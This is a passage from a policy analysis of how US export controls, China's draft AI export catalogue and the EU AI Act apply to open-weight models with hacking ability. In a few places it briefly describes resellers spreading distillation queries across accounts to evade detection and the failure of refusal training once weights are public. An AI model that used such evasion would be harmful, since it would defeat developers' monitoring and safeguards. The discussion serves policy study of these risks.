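Commerce may be able to stop an American release without a new exception if it acts before the weights are public, because the exemption starts only then. Until that point the weights are an item in the United States, and the department could try sending the developer a letter. This would be a bolder use of its power than the June order and would immediately raise the free-speech question. Commerce could act in time, since its June order came three days after Anthropic's launch, and Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for 11 days after the model's launch. But such a letter would apply to an item in the United States,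 so it would not have stopped the release of K3, which Moonshot trained in China.

### The diffusion rule

An earlier American regulation, which lawyers call the AI diffusion rule, had dealt with weights directly. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) introduced controls on advanced chips and on "certain closed" model weights. The weight controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies based in the United States and some allied countries could still send such weights to most destinations without a licence, though not to countries under an arms embargo. These companies also had to store the most advanced American weights securely when they kept them abroad.

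The rule exempted open weights, however much computation was used to train them. Reddie attributes this to the fact that nobody can contain their distribution after publication. Just Security's article also cites a political reason, which is that a California safety bill covering open models had met a fierce backlash before the governor vetoed it.

The rule also exempted any closed model that was weaker than the best open one, even above 10²⁶ FLOP, since guarding weights achieves little when anyone can download a better model. But this let foreign developers decide how much of American AI the rule controlled, because each stronger open release, from any country, would exempt more closed models. If officials had judged strength by the British network tests of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro's results would have given them a reason to stop controlling the weights of Mythos 5. DeepSeek's new release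 policy has the same weakness.

The rule hardly took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted at the time that the formal notice was still to come. In June 2026 Mayer Brown and Reddie still described the controls on weights as unenforced, so the controls seem to have remained in law without being applied. The policy analyst Chris McGuire remarked on ChinaTalk that the same administration had declined to enforce controls on exporting models and then imposed one on using them. Enforcing the old rule would not have addressed the Fable 5 problem, because it covered copies of the weights, not access to a hosted model.

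### Where export controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of their models when they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The argument is strongest for chips, somewhat promising for hosting, and much weaker elsewhere.

With chips, Commerce can at least find the sellers. Since November 2023 American firms have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or to its subsidiaries abroad. Enforcement has been much weaker than the rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce certain newer chip rules, but the 2023 requirement stayed in force, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains. BIS had to confirm this in guidance on 31 May 2026, which Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026)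 describe as a rare weekend release in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, suspects in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American firms had been selling to Chinese subsidiaries abroad for over a year. Buyers may keep using the chips they already have. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, Commerce also relaxed its policy in January 2026 and now considers applications for some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming refusal.

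The Chinese lag shrank during three years of tightening, and critics of chip controls, including Graylin and Rosenwasser, often cite this as evidence that the controls failed. It shows that the controls as applied did not preserve the American lead, but not what consistent enforcement would have done or how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could have bought chips freely. Better enforcement now would mostly affect models not yet trained. For published models, it could only limit how many copies run on large machines.

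New legal powers could matter most for hosting. A foreign customer who rents American servers to run GLM-5.2 is using an exempt model, and under the old advisory opinions the rental is not an export either. But the chips in those servers are controlled items. If the Remote Access Security Act passed, BIS could regulate remote use of them, including by some people running open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for scrapping export controls that don't work, but acknowledges that companies providing access to models are often well placed to deal with misuse. None of this would affect an attacker using a private machine or a cloud provider outside American jurisdiction.

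Export law adds little control over individual users. The Commerce Department can forbid dealings with foreign military intelligence, but enforcing the ban requires knowing who the user is, and a person running a downloaded model has no supplier who could check.

The June order harmed the defence of targets by taking Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to find flaws. Selected American organisations got it back after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. They recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback, which would make them more reluctant to support restrictions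 on open weights.

In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, compares the order to earlier strict controls on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption, which he says encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to build alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser report a similar shift in AI. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have other causes, since the order came only in June and these models are much cheaper. But the 18-day shutdown gave foreign customers a new reason to want models that nobody can switch off.

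### Distillation and the Entity List

In July 2026 American officials turned from Anthropic's models to Chinese companies that they accused of copying these and other models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American firms need a licence to send specified goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List.

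Distillation matters for open weights because it can move an ability past a closed model's safeguards. If a company copies part of what a closed model can do and publishes the copy's weights, the closed model's developer can't monitor the people who use the copy. The developer can try to prevent the copying by looking for accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, but resellers can spread the questions over many accounts.

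It is unclear how much of K3's performance came from distillation. Uren cites two sceptics, neither of whom denies that Moonshot used it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI has an incentive to say that its competitors are copying. The researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks that people overstate the effect of distillation, and that it is becoming less important as training methods change.

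K3 may be weak at writing exploits because it learned from filtered models or because Moonshot trained it less on exploits, and the hacking results don't show which. If filters do keep the most dangerous skills out of the answers used for distillation, stopping distillation would slow Chinese models' general progress more than their progress in hacking.

The threatened penalties would also work indirectly. Moonshot's American suppliers already need a licence to send it advanced chips, so adding it to the Entity List would mainly extend that requirement to other American products. Treasury sanctions could go further and cut off payments and cloud services. But the main sanctions law bars the government from controlling "informational materials", which may include published weights, so it is doubtful that sanctions could stop Americans from downloading them. A penalty that deterred Moonshot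 from publishing the weights of its next model would be more useful than any restriction on the weights of K3.

There is little sign that the threats had this effect. In July, Uren thought the government seemed certain to list some Chinese companies, but it is unclear whether it ever listed Moonshot. Companies and other supporters of open models campaigned against restrictions. An article in Tech Policy Press also called a ban a terrible idea, but said developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks as others do. By 24 September, Hedlin (2026) had listed K3 among the capable open-weight models in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Moonshot published the stronger K3.1 Pro in November.

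### The White House accord

The administration has relied on voluntary commitments from American developers. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, a developer can offer its most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A company planning to publish weights could have them tested during this period, but the order does not require it to.

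The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

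These duties apply to companies whatever kind of model they develop, so an auditor could examine a decision by Meta or OpenAI to publish weights. The standards will probably determine whether auditors have to do this. Auditors could help only before publication, and they have no role at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot, none of which signed.

Strict standards for American open releases could therefore backfire. Just Security warned in a separate article that shutting down open development in the United States would shift users towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. Hedlin wants to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. Such models would give hospitals and governments a better choice, but attackers could still use K3.1 Pro and would have no reason to prefer a safer model.

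## China's draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that would apply to the Chinese companies that built all four of the open-weight models British and American testers compared with closed ones in 2026. American export law cannot stop these companies from releasing models in China. Under the proposal, a developer would need a licence to publish the weights of a very large new model, though officials would grant it automatically. The proposal would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code, but it is unclear whether the ban would cover general-purpose models that can write such code.

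### A draft list and a duty to register

The October proposal uses China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the July 2025 edition, nobody may export a "prohibited" technology under any circumstances, and a "restricted" one needs a review described in other laws. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Han Kun law firm, distinguishes the catalogue from a parallel system for items with both civilian and military uses, which falls under the Export Control Law.

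China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the catalogue in Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents (software that plans and carries out tasks), computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment.

In answers to reporters published the same day, 商务部 (2026) said it would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict the other 26. The banned group includes using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. "Mutate" presumably means rewriting a harmful program so that security software no longer detects it. The restricted group includes using AI to find vulnerabilities. The distinction makes sense, because defenders need to find flaws as much as attackers do but have much less use for new malware.

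The announcement also introduced a registration requirement that took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue is in force, a company must register with the ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. Exports already under way are included. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

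Each company decides for itself whether the draft list covers its technology. If it concludes that the list does, it registers the export with the ministry, reporting the technology, recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price. It does not need the ministry's approval. *Beijing's Turn* (2026), Token Runner's illustrated guide to the announcement, stresses that registration is not a licence.

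### Which models count as restricted

Token Runner quotes the annex to the announcement entry by entry. The technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a "globally leading level", which a note in the annex defines as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

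*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, gives the same conditions and applies them to particular models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but it ranks in the top ten, so it would also count as restricted if DeepSeek had not already published it.

The first condition uses the same number as the American diffusion rule of 2025. But that rule exempted open weights, whereas the Chinese draft covers a model that its developer has not yet published.

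The ranking condition is harder to apply. Leaderboards often disagree, and a company may not know where a new model ranks until outsiders have tested it. The condition also becomes looser as competitors improve, much like the tiers in DeepSeek's own release policy. A model below the other two thresholds could need a licence at launch but not six months later, even though it would be just as good at hacking. The condition therefore suits a government that wants to protect a technological lead better than one worried about misuse.

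None of the three conditions measures hacking ability. A small model trained to find software flaws could fall below all of them, and then only the entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery might apply.

The draft would also ban exports of models that a company trains on China's "core data" and then offers as a service, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Both are categories of sensitive information in Chinese law.

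According to 荣, the draft sets separate thresholds for agents, restricting any that can break a task into at least 20 steps, work with at least 60 other agents at once, or choose among at least 200 outside tools, in each case with a stated level of accuracy or success. Some attack software might qualify, because Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a British test network with more than 20 steps, and frameworks such as ARTEX are designed to plan such sequences.

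### One model, three routes abroad

Suppose a Chinese company has just trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the same size as Kimi K3, which 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) described in July as the largest open model in the world. The new model is restricted because it has more than 2 trillion parameters, regardless of its ranking or training compute. The company's obligations then depend on how it wants to reach users abroad.

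A company that publishes a model's weights is exporting a restricted technology and needs a licence. For open-source releases, the ministry proposes an automatic licence, which would let the company export almost as soon as it files the paperwork. Once the weights are public, the exemption for technology "already in the public domain" applies, and people abroad can copy and install them without a Chinese licence. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction, with models that are already open exempt and future open releases given the automatic licence.

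The company might instead keep the weights private and install the model on a foreign bank's servers. That would move restricted technology out of China, so the company would need an ordinary licence. If it installed the model on its own cloud servers abroad, where it would keep more control, it could qualify for the automatic licence.

Finally, it could keep the model on servers in China and let the bank use it through a website, an app or an API (which lets one program send requests to another). The ministry does not count this as exporting the model's technology, so the company would not need a licence.

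| Route | Under the draft, once final | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Automatic licence | Registration |
| Installing the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence | Registration |
| Offering it as an online service | No licence | Probably no registration |

Unlike this imaginary model, Kimi K3 already has published weights, so the foreign bank can install it without Moonshot's involvement. But the exemption covers only what has become public. If Moonshot retrained K3 privately for the bank, the new weights would probably be restricted, and so would any unpublished methods Moonshot used to train the original.

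These rules apply the least scrutiny where the risk of misuse is greatest. A sale to a bank requires a full review, even though the bank is a known customer and the developer could limit its use by contract. Publishing the weights for anyone to download requires only a filing, and nobody knows who will download them.

The arrangement makes more sense as protection for commercial secrets. A private transfer could give a foreign competitor something that other Chinese companies cannot see, whereas an open release gives it to Chinese companies too. The full licence would therefore mostly affect closed models such as ERNIE 5.0, which 荣 notes cannot use the exemption.

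The Chinese draft, like section 734.7 of the American regulations, would exempt what is already public, so the two countries would treat published weights in much the same way. But a Chinese developer of a large model would have to file before publishing its weights, while an American developer can normally publish without asking the Commerce Department. Even if licences were granted automatically, the filings would give Chinese officials advance notice of each release.

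The usefulness of that notice depends on details the ministry has not explained, such as whether officials could refuse an automatic licence or delay it while someone tests the model. A delay of two or three weeks would be long enough for a quick test of hacking ability like the one on K3, but the announcement does not provide for one.

### The first registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) repeats the account's statement that, after registering, both companies completed open releases and licensed technology for use overseas. The next day, according to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

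According to the account, companies could continue "with their commercialization efforts as usual" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreign users noticed little difference because they could already use DeepSeek's models. It adds that Beijing wants closer oversight of the technology itself, not of access to online services.

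The announcement requires companies to register when they license technology for use abroad, but it does not specify whether putting weights on a public website counts. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, evidently assuming that it does. The requirements are a poor fit for such a release, because a company has to identify the recipient and the destination country, but anyone anywhere can download the weights.

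The procedure is also fast and took these two companies six days at most. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, while the duty was in force. The October reports name only DeepSeek and MiniMax, so it is unclear whether Moonshot registered too.

The ministry does not seem to have finalised the draft by early December. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and the comment period ended on 15 November. 新华网's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), the state news agency's review of AI in November, covers several new policies and standards but mentions no final catalogue. The omission is only indirect evidence, since the review is selective. Unless the ministry has adopted the catalogue without much publicity, companies still have to register but do not yet need the new licences.

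The government had moved fairly quickly up to that point. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the closed-door talks with companies to June 2026 and reports that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report of 7 July that officials were also considering limits on funding for AI start-ups and treating leaks of model technology as a national security offence, neither of which is in Announcement No. 48.

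The registration duty therefore took effect about four months after the first known talks, which is about as long as the shortest estimate of the capability lag. But Z.ai and Moonshot had already published GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 by then. The licences will take longer, and they cannot apply to any model whose weights are released before the catalogue is final.

### A general model with a banned ability

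The automatic licence is for restricted technologies, so a company could not use it to publish anything on the banned list. That would include general-purpose models if they count as technology for generating malicious code. Any model that is good at programming can probably write some kind of malware.

Read broadly, the ban would cover every model with this ability and force leading Chinese developers to stop publishing weights. The ministry is very unlikely to intend this, because it has taken deliberate steps to make open releases easy. Companies have not acted as though they expected it either. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered open releases within days of the announcement, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights of Z.ai's next model became available in the same week.

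Under a narrower and more plausible reading, the ban would cover only technology built to produce malware, such as a specialised attack model or a program that keeps rewriting a virus. Another entry on the banned list has a similar limit. As 荣 explains, it covers high-performance agents only if they are used specially or mainly in sensitive settings such as defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Adding the same words to the entry on malicious code would protect general models from the ban.

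The draft controls would also leave a large gap. Developers could not export a mediocre malware generator, but they could export a general model that is far more useful to criminals under the automatic licence. Developers can also move a skill from one category to the other. A company that merges specialist models into one, as MiniMax says it did with M4, might be barred from exporting a hacking specialist alone but could perhaps publish the same skill as part of the merged model.

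The ministry could close the gap by setting a capability threshold, such as the number of working exploits a model writes in a standard test. It would then need a laboratory to run the test and a rule for models that fall just below the threshold but could exceed it after some retraining by a user. Until the ministry closes the gap, each company has to judge its own model, although the ministry has invited companies with difficulties to consult it.

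The restriction on vulnerability discovery is less of a problem for open releases, because a developer could still get the automatic licence. It could inconvenience defenders, however. A Chinese security firm would need a licence to install an unpublished flaw-finding tool at a hospital in Brazil, for example. The firm might avoid this by running the tool as an online service, but the ministry's assurance about online services refers to large models and may not cover specialised hacking tools.

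The draft would have little effect on existing tools. ARTEX, which a Chinese developer wrote, is closer to specialised attack technology than any general model is. But its code was already public, so the exemption would presumably apply. Even if it did not, a licence requirement would achieve little because so many people already have copies.

### What Beijing may want

Xi Jinping had set out the government's competing aims in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and some observers took this line as a decision in favour of open weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that they overlooked the rest of the speech. The second of Xi's four points about international AI development was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI secure and controllable,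 and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control.

Xi has long treated development and security as goals that China must pursue together, and the country's rules for generative AI give them equal weight. Webster concluded in August that the government wanted both but had not decided how to balance them. The October draft looks like a first attempt to strike that balance.

On the development side, Beijing has good reasons to keep open releases going. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and put pressure on American competitors' prices. Webster adds that Chinese developers are short of chips, which makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model. Published weights let customers run the models on their own hardware. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing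 Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* also describes how developers in other countries improve the models, which partly offsets the effect of American chip controls.

The ministry's answers to reporters support this explanation. The ministry consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, specified what it would not restrict, and said that companies could still export most AI technology freely. It also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed.

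But a government that only wanted to encourage open releases could have exempted them from licensing. By requiring a licence, even an automatic one, Beijing has kept a way to stop them later. Catherine Thorbecke argues in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of models but is "making clear that it can". Gradient Flow had already advised businesses in the summer to keep a backup in case a future Chinese model came without downloadable weights.

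Webster has no doubt that the government could already prevent a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. The licence would make this more routine. Officials would hear of a release before it happened, and could tighten the rules by removing open-source releases from the list of automatic licences, without having to pass a new law or privately pressure a founder.

Commercial and diplomatic advantage explains other parts of the announcement. It also covers methods of making solar cells, and its AI entries include chip design. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who see the list as a way to keep core technologies in the country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the list as part of China's rivalry with the United States.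 荣 regards a legal list of controlled exports as leverage in international negotiations on AI.

Rong also traces the proposal to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that became famous in early 2025 for its AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. The government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said that the deal was off. Under Announcement No. 48, such a change from Chinese to foreign control must be registered in advance if the company owns a listed technology. The Manus case was about who owns Chinese technology, as is much of the draft, and had nothing to do with hacking or open weights.

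Fear of misuse probably also played some part. The ministry said that malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it would be dangerous in the hands of "non-state actors". Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely reason for a future crackdown than political dissent. Dissidents would need expensive hardware to run the best models, and would still have to reach the public through platforms that verify identities and monitor what people write.

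When Webster wrote this in August, the cyber threat had not yet changed the government's mind, and Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models in recent British and American tests. Those results are less reassuring now that K3.1 Pro has matched Claude Mythos 5 on the British test networks. Chinese companies and ministries run software with the same kinds of flaws as everyone else's, and criminals can use a Chinese model against them too.

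Still, concern about misuse explains the two hacking entries much better than it explains the treatment of large models. The thresholds do not measure dangerous abilities, and a developer could get the automatic licence without testing for them. DeepSeek's voluntary policy requires more of the company than the draft would. The draft is most consistent with a government that wants open releases to continue for now, wants advance notice of them, and has not decided when it would refuse one.

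MiniMax's M4 is large enough for its technology to be restricted on size alone, and its hacking abilities were strong enough that MiniMax withheld some of them from the public version. MiniMax only has to register if it publishes the weights before the catalogue is final, but if it publishes them later, officials will have to decide whether a model with these abilities still qualifies for the automatic licence.

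## The EU AI Act and open models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It therefore covers Chinese open-weight models, which American export law cannot stop and which China's draft rules would license automatically. The Act places light duties on the developers of most open models and much heavier ones on the developers of the most capable. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce both sets of duties through its AI Office.

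### Which open models are exempt

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the main provision on these models, requires developers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two requirements if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it.

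De Gregorio argued in 2025 that "free and open-source" was ambiguous, because a strict definition also requires releasing the training data, which most developers of open-weight models withhold. Article 53 largely resolves this ambiguity by listing what the developer must publish, which does not include the training data.

The definition matters little for the strongest models, because a model loses the exemption once it has "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the computing threshold in China's draft catalogue.

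A developer can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the parameters it uses for each token by the tokens in its training data, then by six. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. But many open models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. One with a trillion parameters in total might use 30 billion, and training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold.

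A model can therefore be large and good at hacking without reaching the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can still designate it as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A Commission question-and-answer page lists test results, the number of users and access to tools among the criteria. Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer that disagrees with the designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

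Developers above the threshold can argue that their model is an exception. A statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives their case some support. In it, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models said they had assumed that only five to 15 developers would face the full duties, and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted the Commission to consider raising the threshold, and to enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier capabilities.

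That advice suits closed models better than open ones. Moonshot could use it to argue that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trailed OpenAI's best models, added no frontier risk, even though no earlier open model was as good at hacking. For an open model, the more useful comparison is with what attackers can already download.

### What a developer can still do after publishing

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. They can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice or by other adequate means. The Code is voluntary, but CSET expects companies that sign to have less paperwork and more legal certainty.

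The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires every signatory to examine four risks, including offensive hacking. This risk covers models that enable large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure, either by making attacks much easier for people with little skill or by making them much more damaging, through abilities such as finding flaws and writing exploits automatically. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must assess their risks at each major decision, such as a release or a large training run.

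Evaluation is the easiest duty to continue after a model's weights are published. The Code requires a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market and lighter tests throughout its life, which the developer can keep running on its own copy. Testers must also try to elicit dangerous abilities with about as much effort as a realistic attacker would use. For open weights, that should include retraining the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But if a test finds a new danger a month after release, the developer cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

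The risk is much harder to reduce after a developer publishes the weights. Under the Code, safety measures should withstand attacks, including retraining, and suit the way the developer releases the model. Training models to refuse harmful requests has not met that standard when the weights are public. The Code's examples include widening access in stages and initially withholding the weights. If a model's hacking ability is itself the unacceptable risk, withholding the weights or removing the ability seems to be the only way to satisfy the Code.

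Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP. A developer can meet these deadlines after publishing weights, but only if it finds out about the incident. The Code suggests setting up a channel for reports and watching public forums and known malware for signs of the model. In the 2026 attacks, though, victims and security firms held most of the evidence. DeepSeek could have learned from CrowdStrike's report that Vapor Panda had used one of its models, but the report came out well after the campaign ended.

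The cybersecurity duty protects a model's weights from theft. This matters a great deal before publication, because a thief could release the model before testing is finished. Once the developer makes the weights public, there is nothing left to steal, and the Code ends the duty. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one people can already download. The American diffusion rule contained a similar exemption with the same weakness.

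### The argument about control

De Gregorio mainly argues that the EU wrote its rules for closed models, and that measures such as monitoring and protection against theft achieve little once the weights are public. This criticism was of the Code's third draft. It applies less to the final version, which no longer requires developers to protect the weights indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues add that the final Code steers open-weight developers towards building in safeguards before release, documenting their models clearly and warning the companies that build on them.

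The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the explanatory recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, early notice is especially important for models that a developer plans to release openly, because compliance becomes harder after release. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission could receive this notice months before the planned release of the weights. A signatory must also finalise its safety framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release.

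The law's timing suits open models, because it requires the important steps before publication, when a developer can do nearly everything useful about the model. But it doesn't resolve who should decide whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office does not approve releases, so the developer makes that judgement itself. Under the Code, developers of open and closed models make the same self-assessment, even though the developer of an open model can't correct a wrong judgement later.

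An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 made a related complaint about all the most demanding duties. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the letter's signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify what developers declare about their computing power and test results. Open weights make part of this easier because anyone can count the parameters and repeat the tests, but only after the model is released. The number of training tokens is not recorded in the weights, so the Commission would still have to obtain the developer's records to check its FLOP figure.

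### A Chinese release and its European users

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and posts the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, and thousands of Europeans download them. The company is the model's "provider", the party that must meet the Act's obligations, even though the download is free. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Downloading the model does not make the Europeans its providers.

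The company should have notified the Commission, appointed a representative in the EU and carried out the four duties before it posted any of the model's files. If it did not, or if the AI Office doubts its work, the office can start by requesting documents and information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. The office can also download the model and evaluate it, without needing the developer to provide access as it would for a closed model.

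Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission its strongest powers. The Commission can ask a provider to take measures to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

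The Commission can enforce these requests with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for a false or incomplete answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It would be harder to collect a fine from a Chinese start-up with no offices or bank accounts in Europe.

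If the Commission ordered a withdrawal, the company would have to take down its official files and stop selling access to the model in the EU. A recall would go further and require the company to try to take the model out of use. The order would bind the company but not people who had copied the files, and would have no force over someone who downloaded them in Brazil. Modified versions under other names would be particularly hard to find.

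Users who raise little concern are the most likely to obey a recall. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (张颖, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software and that the Estonian firm Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. Companies like these would probably drop a recalled model, if only on legal advice, while a ransomware gang would keep it. A recall of published weights could therefore easily hurt European defenders more than attackers.

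An order would still cut off attackers in Europe who rely on the developer's hosted service, discourage cloud companies from offering the model, and make the developer more careful about its next release. The Commission would achieve most by acting between the launch of a hosted model and the publication of its weights, when the model is on the European market and the developer still has the only copy. For Kimi K3 this interval was 11 days, which is very short for a request, an evaluation and a dialogue. MiniMax's M4 has been in this interval since 3 December 2026. If MiniMax sells it to Europeans and the model has systemic risk, the AI Office can ask for the risk assessment before the company publishes the weights.

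A developer can try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe from its licence, as Tencent has done with some of its Hunyuan models, though this does not stop people there from downloading the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a clear exclusion moves the provider's duties to whoever builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. The AI Office can more easily enforce the duties against this new provider, but the new provider had no part in training the model and may be unable to supply the required documents.

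### When a European company modifies the model

A company in Lyon that adapted the same Chinese model would become the provider of a new model only if its changes were substantial, which the Commission measures mainly by the computing power used to make them. *Navigating the AI Act*, a guide from the accountancy firm BDO, gives the threshold as more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For this model, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission's guidelines instead use a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

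Few companies come near this threshold. If the company in Lyon spends 3 × 10²¹ FLOP on training the model on French tax law, it has used a ten-thousandth of the original compute and has no obligations as a provider of the model, though it may have other obligations for the product it builds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* argues that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

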